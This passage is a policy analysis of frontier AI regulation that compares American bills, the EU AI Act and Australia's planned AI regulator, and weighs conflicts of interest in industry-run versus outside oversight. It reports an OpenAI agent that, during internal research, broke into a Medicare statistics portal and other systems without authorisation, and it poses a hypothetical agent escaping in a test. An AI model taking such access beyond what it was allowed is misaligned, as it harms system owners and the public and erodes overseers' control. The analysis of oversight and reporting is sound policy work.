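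*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the revised bill with two newer ones on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. That is a considerable change from the summer's draft and from the Senate proposal described in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

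FRONTIER prescribes the least, relying on independent verification organisations and setting no binding federal safety standards. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, one supporter, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, argued that technology moves too fast for fixed rules and that competing verifiers could keep up. But competition could also weaken verification if developers were free to choose the most lenient verifier. ARI's rules on fees and on who assigns the verifiers are meant to reduce that risk.

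Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent verification organisations, but it would make government approval a condition of releasing an advanced model. It is the closest of the three to the licensing of lawyers. In September, Schiff (2026) cited social media as an example of what happens when Congress leaves technology companies to regulate themselves (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

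The SAFE AI Act would rely least on private bodies. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before staff or the public used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improved and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models that affected other people.

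Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the bills but criticise its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not begin for 18 months. Maloy's support makes SAFE AI the only one of the three bills with a sponsor from each party. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

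The companies do not agree on who should regulate them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and said it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now. Lawmakers therefore learn little from a company's support for a strong regulator until they can read which powers the company would give it.

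### What the European Commission can do

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It does this through its AI Office, and national authorities do not share the task. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to determine whether the developer has complied, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, for the evaluation.

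A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert about a model that may pose a serious risk, and companies that build products on a model can complain that its developer has broken the rules. Ordinary users have no equivalent right under these provisions, whereas any client can complain about an Australian lawyer.

The Commission can require a developer to comply with the rules or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model from the market or order a recall. The maximum fine for breaking the rules, withholding information or refusing access is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

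Unlike MONITOR, the AI Act does not require approval before release. Developers must notify the Commission when a model meets the Act's test for systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the main American proposals, so the European rules cover more models. But the Commission may begin to examine a model only after the public has started using it, which is late if the danger is that someone could copy the model or use it in an attack.

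The Act leaves much of the technical detail to others. Independent experts drafted a code of practice with advice from developers, civil society groups and academics. The code is voluntary, but following it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. European standards organisations can later supply more formal standards, and Thomas points out that most participants in those organisations come from industry. Thomas therefore argues that even the European system is moving towards an SRO.

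That comparison leaves out who decides cases. An SRO investigates its members and makes the first decision, whereas European standards organisations can do neither. The Commission investigates, decides and imposes the fine, so this is independent regulation in which industry helps write the rules, much like Victoria's system for solicitors. The Commission is independent of developers but not of politics, because national governments nominate the commissioners who lead it.

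## What has Australia decided for frontier AI?

The Australian government has decided to create an AI safety regulator and place duties on frontier developers, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced the necessary law. It announced the plan on 10 November, seven weeks after revealing that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health statistics portal. The regulator would be a public body able to penalise developers. Its independence from them would depend on its appointments, its funding and any powers it hands to industry, and the government has announced little about these.

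### From voluntary guidance to a planned law

In September 2024 the government released a voluntary AI safety standard and a discussion paper on "mandatory guardrails" for high-risk uses of AI. The paper set out three options, two that would adapt existing laws and a third that would create a separate act modelled on the European Union's (Olbrycht-Palmer, 2024, *Looming Crackdown on AI*). The government's consultations had found that Australia's regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI, according to AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*.

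The government then changed course. In October 2025 the National AI Centre, a government body that encourages businesses to use AI responsibly, published guidance with six recommended practices. The guidance effectively replaced the voluntary standard, according to the law firm MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. In December the National AI Plan set aside the mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws, as IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* explains.

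Under the plan, each regulator deals with AI in its own field. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, for example, oversees AI in medical devices. *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), the part of the plan on risk, adds that the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary. This approach suits products that already have a regulator, but it is less suited to dangers that arise inside a developer, because no medical or financial regulator supervises how an American company tests an unreleased model.

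The government did create one specialist body, the Australian AI Safety Institute. Ministers announced it on 25 November 2025 and planned to open it in early 2026, according to MLex's *New AI safety institute to respond to risks, harms, Australian government says* (2025). The institute tests models and advises ministers and existing regulators, which still enforce the law. It also works with frontier developers under memorandums of understanding, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science*. Such agreements generally depend on the developer's continued cooperation.

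Legislation returned to the agenda in July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a set of "Australian Standards for AI". *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, is mainly about data centres' use of power and water and protecting creative work from unauthorised use in training, and mentions safety only briefly. According to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, the government also set up an Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department to draft the standards, with a bill due in early 2027.

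The standards had a commercial purpose too. Albanese and colleagues said they would speed up approvals, and Ayres, the industry minister, spoke of "securing critical AI investments". An office with both aims might hesitate to recommend safety rules that could drive an investor away, which is one reason to give enforcement to a separate body.

### The Medicare portal breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for data on Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

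OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way, without an account or password, to make the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file on the server.

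| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |
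| 23 September | Albanese tells the public | 96 |

OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability" and offered to brief the agency and supply evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), an article on a site that tracks AI incidents, the Guardian later reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email. The Guardian also reported that the agent had entered three other systems in June.

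OpenAI says that the breach was unintentional and that it found no evidence the agent had seen patient records. It discovered the incident while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologised for the unauthorised access and for the company's response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and that the company conceded it had mishandled the matter. Albanese called the direct privacy consequences "minor" but the incident unacceptable.

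A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and then at least 29 more to tell the agency. A reporting law could have cut the 29 days to one or two, but finding the breach sooner would have required better monitoring. After the email arrived, the government took nine more days to inform its own senior cybersecurity officials. A new law would therefore need to set a deadline and give developers a contact point that someone monitors at all hours.

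The incident also shows how much depends on what the developer chooses to disclose. In August OpenAI announced its concern about Astra within a day, but it took four weeks to warn Australia of a breach it already knew about.

### What the rapid review recommended

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review of the incident. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, published on 24 September, the review covered reporting rules, the duties of AI companies during an incident, whether existing offences and penalties were an adequate deterrent, and the government's own response. Services Australia and the AI Safety Institute took part, so the review included agencies whose work it was examining.

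The government released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all, but it withheld the report. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". Outsiders cannot check his claim or see why the reviewers preferred one remedy to another, though there may be good reasons to keep details of a vulnerability secret.

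Three recommendations bear most directly on developers. Bot Mutiny quotes their wording:

- **Recommendation 3** is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents.
- **Recommendation 4** is to explore ways of encouraging prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for developers and others who disclose them.
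- **Recommendation 8** is to consider changing the criminal law. One option is criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of regulation. Another is a "failure to prevent" offence, for a company that develops a model that does harm and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

These recommendations commit the government to less than some headlines implied. Albanese told reporters that they included mandatory reporting, but recommendation 3 is only that the government consider it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that the review created no duty to report and set no start date. The government made a firmer promise of mandatory reporting when it separately announced a regulator on the same day.

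Recommendations 4 and 8 could also conflict. The proposed protection is modelled on Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how agencies may use information a company gives them about a cyber incident. Similar rules for AI would make developers more willing to report incidents, but could make it harder to punish a developer based on its own report. Queensland's Legal Services Commission makes a similar trade-off when it offers leniency to lawyers who volunteer evidence. For AI, parliament could protect prompt reports while still allowing penalties for developers that hide an incident or fail to fix its cause.

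Criminal law can be difficult to apply to autonomous agents because many offences depend on what a person intended or knew, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the breach. Tony Burke, the Home Affairs Minister, said no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The proposed "failure to prevent" offence would allow a prosecutor to focus on the company's precautions instead. A court would decide which steps were reasonable, but only after the harm had occurred.

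### The six duties and the new regulator

The planned law would apply to all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The table lists the six duties as the Guardian reported them, with questions that the drafters of a bill would have to answer.

| Proposed duty | What the bill would have to settle |
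|---|---|
| Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment | Whether this covers models that a company builds and uses only overseas |
| Identify and manage serious risks from its models | Which risks are serious, and who decides that the company has done enough |
| Rapidly notify the government of incidents | The deadline, and whether near misses count |
| Allow independent evaluation of its models | Whether evaluators get access before release, and to what |
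| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Whether the regulator can reject a weak framework |
| Respond to updated standards and rules as technology changes | Who writes the updates |

The first duty is the most relevant to the Medicare breach, which happened during OpenAI's internal work. Rules that applied only after a model went on the market, or only to its public version, might not have covered it. But when reporters asked Albanese whether the incident would have breached the proposed laws, he did not answer directly.

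The regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", though the government has given no amounts. Albanese said the regulator would oversee security, identify serious risks and conduct independent evaluations (Reuters, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, The Express Tribune, 2026). But officials told Information Age that the AI Safety Institute would do the evaluations. White describes the two bodies as working in coordination (*Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*).

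The accounts are compatible if the institute tests models and the regulator acts on the results. This would keep scarce technical staff in one place, but the regulator would rely on another body for its main evidence. The institute is part of the industry department, so a minister wanting to avoid a confrontation with a developer might be able to influence its priorities, even if the regulator had strong legal protection. Parliament could reduce this risk by letting the regulator order a test, see all the results and hire other evaluators.

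### What remains undecided

The government has not publicly settled who would appoint the regulator's head or on what grounds a minister could dismiss that person. This matters because a minister could use a safety investigation as leverage in the government's other disputes with the same companies. The government has refused OpenAI and Anthropic an exemption from copyright law for training their models, and it wants data centres to pay for their own new power supply.

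Funding is also undecided. The government promised the AI Safety Institute A$29.9 million. One American proposal puts the cost of a skilled AI engineer at US$1 million a year. At that rate, the money would pay for about 20 engineers for one year, with nothing left for computing power. Not all of the institute's staff need to be engineers of that kind, and it can share work with its foreign counterparts. Still, these figures suggest that a regulator with the same duties as the European Commission's AI Office would need much more money.

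It is also unclear whether the regulator could delegate work to industry. The proposed duty to allow "independent evaluation" would seem to rule out a developer assessing its own test results, but it might let the developer choose and pay private evaluators. A bill that merely allowed delegation, as the Uniform Law does for lawyers, would leave this open.

The bill could also change before it becomes law. Parliament's Joint Select Committee on AI was due to report on 30 November on matters including national security, cybersecurity and the adequacy of existing laws, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). Legislation is not due until 2027. Until it passes, developers can largely choose whether to tell the Australian government about an incident like the Medicare breach.

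### How industry, unions and researchers reacted

OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that such reporting was then voluntary. Their support is useful, but reporting an incident after it happens is less demanding for a developer than giving outsiders access to an unreleased model or delaying a release to improve security.

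The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, called for clear requirements for the people who test models and investigate incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, said that laws "only work when capable, trusted technology professionals put them into practice". Alexander Saeri, a researcher at the University of Queensland and MIT, had raised a related concern in 2025, saying in Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI safety institute* that the AI Safety Institute would need money for talent and for the computing resources to probe frontier models.

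Unions had supported the institute when the government announced it. Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions called it an important first step towards making developers and users of AI comply with Australian law, according to techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*. A year later, the government proposed a regulator that could compel them to comply.

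Researchers found the July 2026 announcements promising but vague. Writers at ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, called the standards a good starting point but said it was unclear how well the government would carry them out. Henry Fraser, a law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, could not tell what powers the Office of AI would have and wanted much better funding for the AI Safety Institute. The November plan resolves part of this criticism by naming an enforcer, but it does not address the institute's funding.

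The sharpest disagreement was about punishment. Several Australian experts wanted the authorities to prosecute OpenAI over the breach, but the Guardian reported that the company would not face criminal penalties. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, argued that the people who run AI companies should be criminally liable because the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". The review's "failure to prevent" offence would not go that far because it targets the company, whereas lawyer discipline falls on individuals.

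### How Australia shares rule-making with online companies

Australia already has a co-regulatory scheme for technology companies under the Online Safety Act 2021. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists the act's enforceable industry codes among the government's existing tools against harm from AI. Industry associations draft a code for each part of the online industry, such as social media or app stores, and consult the public on it. The eSafety Commissioner, a public official appointed by a minister, can register the code only if it provides "appropriate community safeguards". If a draft falls short, the Commissioner can reject it and write a binding standard instead.

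The Commissioner also enforces the codes and standards, and a court can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The associations therefore have a large say in the rules but do not decide whether their members have broken them. They have less power over their members than the Law Society of New South Wales has over solicitors.

The associations submitted eight draft codes for the first round, which dealt with the most harmful material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist content. In mid-2023 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, registered five of them. She held back the code for search engines because companies had begun adding generative AI to search and the draft did not cover it. The associations rewrote that code, and she registered it a few months later.

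Commissioner Inman Grant rejected the other two drafts, one for messaging and email and the other for a broad group of websites, apps and online storage services. One of her main objections was that the drafts did not commit enough of these services to detecting known child abuse material. She then wrote standards for both groups, which took effect in December 2024. The standard for websites and apps also covers some generative AI services and platforms that distribute AI models.

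The scheme shows that an official can let industry draft rules without having to accept weak ones. Thomas's July design for an industry-funded American body relies on the same threat. But the Australian process took almost three years, from the start of the act in January 2022 to the start of the last two standards, and frontier developers release several generations of models in that time. An AI law could set interim rules that apply while industry drafts its own.

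A weak draft on frontier AI would also be harder to recognise. Companies already had established methods for detecting known child abuse images, so the Commissioner could see which services a draft had left out. There is much less agreement on how to test whether a model is dangerous or whether its safeguards will hold.

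## Where would conflicts of interest arise in each model for frontier AI?

An industry body would face conflicts of interest at almost every step of a disciplinary case, because its members would pay for it, choose part of its board and compete with the company under investigation. An outside regulator would avoid the conflicts that come from membership and rivalry, but it would still depend on developers for evidence, probably for funding, and for many of the people qualified to work for it.

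### One late report under three designs

Suppose a developer's staff discover on 1 March that one of its AI agents, during an internal test, broke into the computers of a company that manages hospital bookings. Developers must by law report such incidents within three days, but this one waits until 1 June. It may have broken two rules, one on containing its models and one on reporting.

The facts resemble the Medicare breach, except that OpenAI waited about one month after finding that breach, not three. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give agencies a detailed account. It later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. If the hypothetical developer offered the same explanation, someone would have to decide whether it was sincere or an excuse for keeping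 quiet.

The table compares three options for who decides cases. The industry body resembles FINRA, with compulsory membership and a supervising agency. The referral design copies New South Wales, where a public commissioner receives every case, can refer it to the professional association and can take it back. The outside regulator handles every case itself.

| | Industry body | Referral, with power to take the case back | Outside regulator |
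|---|---|---|---|
| Learns of the breach on 1 June | The industry body | The commissioner | The regulator |
| Investigates | The body's staff | The association's staff, unless the commissioner keeps the case | The regulator's staff |
| Can drop the case | The body | The association or the commissioner | The regulator |
| Can override a decision to drop it | The supervising agency, if it finds out | The commissioner, who already knows about the case | Nobody, unless the statute lets outsiders challenge the decision |
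| Can override a penalty | The agency, then a court | The commissioner, then a tribunal or court | A court |

The three designs may do equally badly until 1 June, because only the developer knows what happened. The bookings company might notice the intrusion itself. Hugging Face detected an intrusion in July before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to the security firm Clearwater (2026). But Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI's email. If the bookings company doesn't notice, discovery depends on an employee speaking up or an inspector reading the developer's records.

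Under the industry body, investigators ask for the agent's logs and an explanation. By then the developer has fixed the flaw and apologised to the bookings company, so the investigators might close the case if the developer promises to report faster next time. The developer would have no reason to appeal, and the supervising agency might never hear of the case.

Under referral, the commissioner has a record of the case from the day of the report. If the commissioner refers the case to the association and the association proposes to close it, the commissioner can take it back and decide afresh. But the commissioner will see a reason to do so only if someone in the office can read the logs and spot what the association missed. If the office reads only the association's closing letter, it will nearly always agree to close the case.

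Referral has a further problem when the profession is very small. In 1993 the NSW Law Reform Commission wanted an ombudsman to investigate a complaint directly if it concerned a member of a professional council or someone else involved in the complaints system. Few complaints would fall under that exception in a profession of tens of thousands of lawyers. But an association of five AI developers would probably give each of them a seat or a vote, so the exception would cover every complaint and none would be referred.

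The outside regulator has no members to protect, but the government behind it may have its own interests. If the agent had entered a government system, a thorough investigation could embarrass ministers by exposing weak security. Information Age reports that after the Medicare breach, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce it before they were ready to.

The supervisor could also be a victim. Under Bessent's plan, the SEC would supervise the industry body. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported another set of intrusions in September. A statute could name a substitute to decide cases in which the usual regulator or supervisor was a victim.

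### Representing and policing the same companies

An association that lobbied for developers would have a reason to play down the late report. While its investigators studied the case, its lobbyists might be telling parliament that companies already report incidents promptly, and a published finding against the developer would contradict them. The investigators would not need orders to be lenient, because they would know that such a finding would undermine their employer's lobbying.

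Sympathy could have the same effect without any calculation. The NSW Law Reform Commission quoted Britain's National Consumer Council, which thought that professionals could imagine a colleague's problems more easily than a client's. Engineers who had run similar tests would understand how an agent escaped and why their counterparts wanted the full story before telling anyone. They might think less about the bookings company, which had a security flaw for three months while someone else knew about it.

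The American Bar Association, which represents lawyers, shared this concern and recommended that each state's highest court control lawyer discipline. It argued that elected bar officials who run the process create an appearance of conflict, however fairly they behave. The Law Society of England and Wales tried a milder remedy, moving its complaints bureau from its London headquarters to the Midlands and encouraging a "culture of independence" there. England nevertheless gained a statutory ombudsman to review how the associations handled complaints.

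For AI, a legislature could remove much of this conflict by banning the industry body from lobbying and leaving advocacy to the companies or a separate association. But the board's industry members would still work for developers and see cases from a developer's point of view.

### Who pays, and how much?

A levy based on revenue would make an AI regulator depend heavily on its largest payer. Suppose the regulator needs US$100 million a year and five developers share the bill in proportion to their revenue. The table uses invented revenue shares and, for comparison, divides the same budget equally among 45,000 solicitors, roughly the number in New South Wales.

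| Payer | Share of the budget | Annual payment |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 40% | US$40 million |
| Developer B | 25% | US$25 million |
| Developer C | 20% | US$20 million |
| Developer D | 10% | US$10 million |
| Developer E | 5% | US$5 million |
| One solicitor among 45,000 | 0.002% | About US$2,200 |

Developer A's share is 18,000 times the solicitor's. If A stopped paying, the other four would have to pay two-thirds more to maintain the budget, whereas each remaining solicitor would owe only about five cents more if one solicitor stopped. Charging the five developers equal amounts would help only a little, because each would still provide 20% of the budget.

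This matters most if a payer can choose whether to pay. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded AI evaluators to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies to rate their bonds. An agency that gave harsh ratings could lose customers to a more generous one. The comparison fits auditors hired by developers, but it fits a single regulator funded by a compulsory levy less well, because a developer could not switch to another regulator. A developer could still challenge the levy in court or lobby to reduce it, and A would have far more reason to do so than any solicitor.

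A levy could also discourage strong penalties. Suppose the regulator collects a fixed percentage of revenue and suspends A's main model, halving A's revenue. If A's customers do not switch to other developers, the regulator loses a fifth of its income. It could avoid this by setting its budget first and dividing it among the developers, but the other four would then pay US$75 million between them instead of US$60 million.

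Thomas's proposed charge on companies that supply computing power would reduce the developers' leverage but not eliminate it, because Google both sells computing power and builds frontier models. The suppliers would pass the cost on to all their customers, including foreign developers that use American data centres. The statute would set a minimum and maximum charge as a percentage of spending on computing.

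It is not unusual for a regulated group to fund an outside body. The NSW Law Reform Commission proposed funding its ombudsman through a modest surcharge on lawyers' practising certificates. Because so many lawyers would have paid, none could have threatened the ombudsman's budget. Without as many payers, an AI regulator would need other protection, such as a reserve large enough to replace the biggest payer's contribution for a year.

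### Who controls the evidence?

In the worked case, the developer holds nearly all the evidence against itself. The agent's logs would show what it did to the bookings company. To find out why the developer waited, investigators would also need the messages in which managers discussed when to report. A developer might share the logs as technical cooperation, but it would probably not volunteer the messages.

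Companies currently decide what outside evaluators can see. Nguyen and colleagues describe developers granting access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. An evaluator who embarrassed a company might therefore not get to test its next model. Nguyen and colleagues propose putting a company's funding commitments and model access into the same multiyear agreement, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either. A legal right of access would be stronger because it would not depend on the company's willingness to sign.

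Poor access also makes outside testing look more thorough than it is. Mehta suggests weighting testers' hours by how much of the model they can examine, so that an hour with only the ordinary interface would count for a fifth of an hour with full access to the model's internal workings. On those weights, outsiders using the ordinary interface would need 500 hours to match 100 hours with full access, if all the testers were equally skilled and independent. Mehta calls the weights placeholders, but the problem is real, as even government safety institutes often get less access than companies' own testers.

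Technical monitoring cannot fully replace the power to demand records. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use. Companies already use the basic technology for 15 of these commercially. But Ansari found them ready only where the company running the model cooperates, and investigators of a late report cannot assume that it will.

An outside regulator may have more trouble getting information from developers than an industry body would. Developers might be warier of confiding in an agency that can prosecute them, and its staff may not know which records to request. The regulator would therefore need the power to inspect without warning, a rule requiring developers to keep logs for several years, and penalties for destroying them.

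### Staff who may want a job with a developer

Any body that disciplines AI developers would compete with them for staff, and only a few companies offer well-paid frontier work. An investigator on the late-report case might hope to join the developer one day. An AI specialist who offends one developer may lose a large part of the job market, whereas a lawyer who offends one firm can apply to thousands of others.

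The usual remedy is a waiting period before officials can join a company they regulated. A two-year ban on working for any developer would rule out most of the best-paid jobs in frontier AI, making it even harder for the regulator to recruit. The regulator could pay staff during the ban. It could also require them to disclose job talks with a company as soon as the talks began and to give up any case involving that company.

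Nguyen and colleagues would make evaluation a profession of its own, with stable careers, scholarships for students who agree to work in public service, and rules on conflicts of interest. That would take years, and until then a regulator would probably have to borrow staff from developers. Thomas would let companies lend engineers to the committees that draft rules, but would leave inspections to permanent staff. That seems sensible, because a borrowed engineer's next promotion may depend on the company that lent them.

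Board members can also lose their independence over time, which critics of FINRA call "composition drift". A public member might have no ties to the industry when appointed, then later advise an investor or buy shares in a supplier. FINRA treats board members as independent if they have no material business relationship with a member firm. An AI body would need to check members' independence every year and also count relationships with developers' main investors and suppliers.

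### Can rivals judge each other fairly?

Rival developers would have reasons to be too lenient or too harsh with each other. Leniency is likely where they share a problem. On 30 July, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic announced a similar incident involving three of its own models, according to Clearwater. Anthropic had found the incident in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. An Anthropic engineer who judged OpenAI's case that August would also have been setting the standard for Anthropic's own case.

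Commercial rivalry could have the opposite effect. Thomas expects it to make an industry body enforce its rules, since a developer that can meet a rule more cheaply than its rivals will want the rule applied to them. That is plausible, but enforcement would then focus on the rules that cost competitors most, which may not be the rules that prevent the most harm. A developer with excellent monitoring might insist on strict monitoring for everyone while ignoring its own weak protection against model theft.

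Rivals' incentives would also depend on the size of the penalty. Fining a developer for a late report would bring them little benefit and make similar fines against them more likely, whereas suspending the developer's best model could bring them thousands of customers. Rivals would therefore probably be lenient when the penalty was small and eager to impose a large one, whatever the facts of the case.

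Judging a rival would also raise problems under competition law. Investigators might need to know how a developer's model works and when the developer plans to release it. If they shared this with competing developers, those companies could copy the model or change their own plans. A joint decision to keep a competitor's product off the market could also look like a boycott.

Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety work. The exception could safely cover warnings about dangerous flaws and help with drafting rules. If it also covered votes by rivals on penalties, it would remove a legal protection that smaller developers especially need. The independent majority and elected industry members in Thomas's design would reduce this risk. But Thomas also warns of voting blocs among companies with shared owners, so it would be safer to let rivals give evidence but not sit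 on the panel that decides penalties.

### How far does the comparison with lawyers hold?

The small number of developers strengthens the case against self-discipline. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimated that international rules for frontier AI could focus on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies. A law society can usually find a committee member who has never met the accused solicitor and does not compete with them, but an association of 5 to 10 developers could not find a disinterested member to hear any case.

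The lack of complainants also strengthens the conflict of interest. Clients often know when a lawyer has missed a deadline or kept their money, and even the law societies that investigated badly had their complaint letters on file. A dangerous AI model may prompt no complaints. One that could help someone make a biological weapon might satisfy every user until one of them tried to make one. The early warnings would be test results, near misses and employees' worries, all inside the company. If developers also controlled discipline, they could drop a case and outsiders might not know it had existed.

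But this difference also weakens the comparison. The Australian evidence is mainly about how well different bodies handled complaints, and a regulator could do that well but be poor at inspecting a company that nobody had complained about. An AI regulator would need to spend much of its effort on inspection, and the closest Australian parallel to that is the audit of solicitors' trust accounts.

A heavy caseload helped to explain the poor investigations by the Law Society of New South Wales. A developers' association would have few members to watch and could examine serious incidents closely, so its investigations might well be better than the Law Society's, even though its conflicts of interest would be worse.

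Penalties for lawyers would also work differently for AI developers. When a court strikes off a solicitor, clients can choose from thousands of others. Banning one of five developers could disrupt hospitals, banks and software companies that had built its models into their work, so even a fully independent regulator would hesitate. A company can also dismiss the manager who delayed the report and carry on, whereas a solicitor who loses a practising certificate has to stop practising. Thomas's proposal to license developers' safety officers would put some individuals in a position like a solicitor's, though not necessarily the executives with most control over the decision.

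Frontier developers also work across borders. A state can stop a lawyer from practising in its courts, but Australia can only restrict an American company's Australian business, not stop it from training a model in the United States. OpenAI's agents reached government systems in both countries in 2026, so two national regulators might each have seen part of the same failure. An international industry body would have the advantage that it could see all of it, but Nguyen and colleagues expect other governments to be reluctant to accept standards from a body funded by American companies.

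Belfield suggests a stronger control, under which governments would let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced AI chips only if they followed the rules. This would be the nearest equivalent to a practising certificate, because developers cannot train frontier models without these chips. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, so the control is powerful for governments with authority over those companies but largely unavailable to others.

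### The case for involving industry

In the worked case, an industry body might understand the breach sooner than anyone else. Its engineers could read the agent's logs on the day they arrived, recognise how the agent escaped and check whether other members' agents could do the same. Mehta warns that a way around one company's safeguards may work against similar systems elsewhere before any single company's review catches it. Warning all developers quickly could prevent more harm than a fine a year later.

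Developers might also speak more frankly to engineers who face the same problems, and an industry body could change its rules without waiting for parliament. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a government regulator the same advantages through high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures. But Congress has repeatedly given them to supervised industry bodies, such as those in finance and energy, and never to a direct regulator. If a legislature will not pay for capable public investigators, an expert industry body may be better than an independent regulator that lacks expertise.

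These reasons support involving industry in understanding and repairing a failure more than they support letting it decide on a penalty. Once engineers have explained how the agent escaped, a decision-maker can judge whether a three-month wait was reasonable without knowing how to build a model. Faster procedures would not have helped much between March and June, when the delay occurred within the developer.

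A regulator could use industry experts while keeping these roles apart. It could send every developer an immediate technical warning, ask engineers from other companies to explain the flaw in writing, and publish their advice unless it would help an attacker. Others could then challenge the experts' reasoning, and the experts' employers would have no vote. The regulator would have to rely on its own staff or on academics to review information about an unreleased model, because showing that information to rivals would recreate the competition problem.

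### Which remedies address which conflicts?

Legislatures have five main structural remedies to choose from, and each works on a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | Conflict it mainly addresses | Effect in the worked case | What it does not solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside body receives every report | Representing and policing the same companies | The association cannot close the case without anyone else knowing it existed | The three months before the report |
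| An outside body can take over cases | Representing and policing; rivals' leniency | The commissioner can reverse the decision to close the case in August | A commissioner without the staff or records to see what went wrong |
| Independent members form a majority | Rivals judging rivals | Competitors cannot impose or block a penalty on their own | Members who later acquire ties, or who see only what industry staff show them |
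| The decision-maker publishes reasons | Control of information | The bookings company and the public can see why the decision-maker accepted the excuse | Evidence the developer never handed over |
| Funding does not depend on the companies' consent | Funding | The developer cannot threaten the budget for the investigation | Dependence on the companies for evidence and staff |

None of the five does much about investigators who hope to work for a developer. That conflict requires separate rules on pay, waiting periods and the disclosure of job discussions.

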